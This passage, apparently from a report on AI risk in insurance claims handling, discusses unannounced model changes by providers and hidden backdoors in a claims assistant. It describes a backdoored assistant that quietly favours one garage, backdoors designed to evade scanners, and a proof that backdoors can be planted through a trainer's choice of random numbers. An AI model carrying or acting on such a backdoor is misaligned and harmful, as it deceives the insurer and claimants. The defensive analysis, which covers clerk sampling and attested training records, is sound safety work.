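| A tool that joins during a run | Nobody was responsible | An approved list and someone to maintain it |
| A changed bank account and a valid payment | Nobody looked | Tests that follow a claim through the whole system |
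| A forged policy document | Nobody was responsible | An owner for the document store |

Better process would close most of these gaps, mostly at low cost. Assigning responsibility is harder because it is often split between organisations. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one customers are using, which makes published tests weaker evidence about the deployed system. The provider knows what it changed but may have no duty to tell the insurer, which can't see the change but is answerable for its decisions. A contract could require the provider to announce every change to the model or to how it runs. A small insurer probably couldn't negotiate that alone, so an industry body or a regulator might have to ask for it.

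The boundary between the causes can also move. An outside test can show that a hosted model has changed but not what changed. For the insurer this is a case of "nobody could tell", yet solving it needs no scientific advance, because the provider could tell the insurer what changed.

The hidden backdoor does need new research. Scanners have to detect backdoors whose triggers vary or whose harm takes a different form each time, and they have to work on models much larger than 14 billion weights. Researchers should also test them on backdoors designed to evade them by people who know how they work. Until then, the insurer can limit what a backdoored assistant can do, and have clerks decide a random sample of claims before they see its draft. If the assistant keeps favouring one garage and the clerks don't, somebody should investigate.

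Better methods of scanning the weights won't help with the networks in the proof by Bogdanov and colleagues, but a training record might. In the proof, a dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in how it chooses the random numbers for the first layer. Trainers couldn't plant this particular backdoor if they had to take those numbers from a public source they couldn't influence, and if sealed hardware of the kind Atlas uses attested that they had done so. A buyer could check that record without searching the weights for a backdoor.
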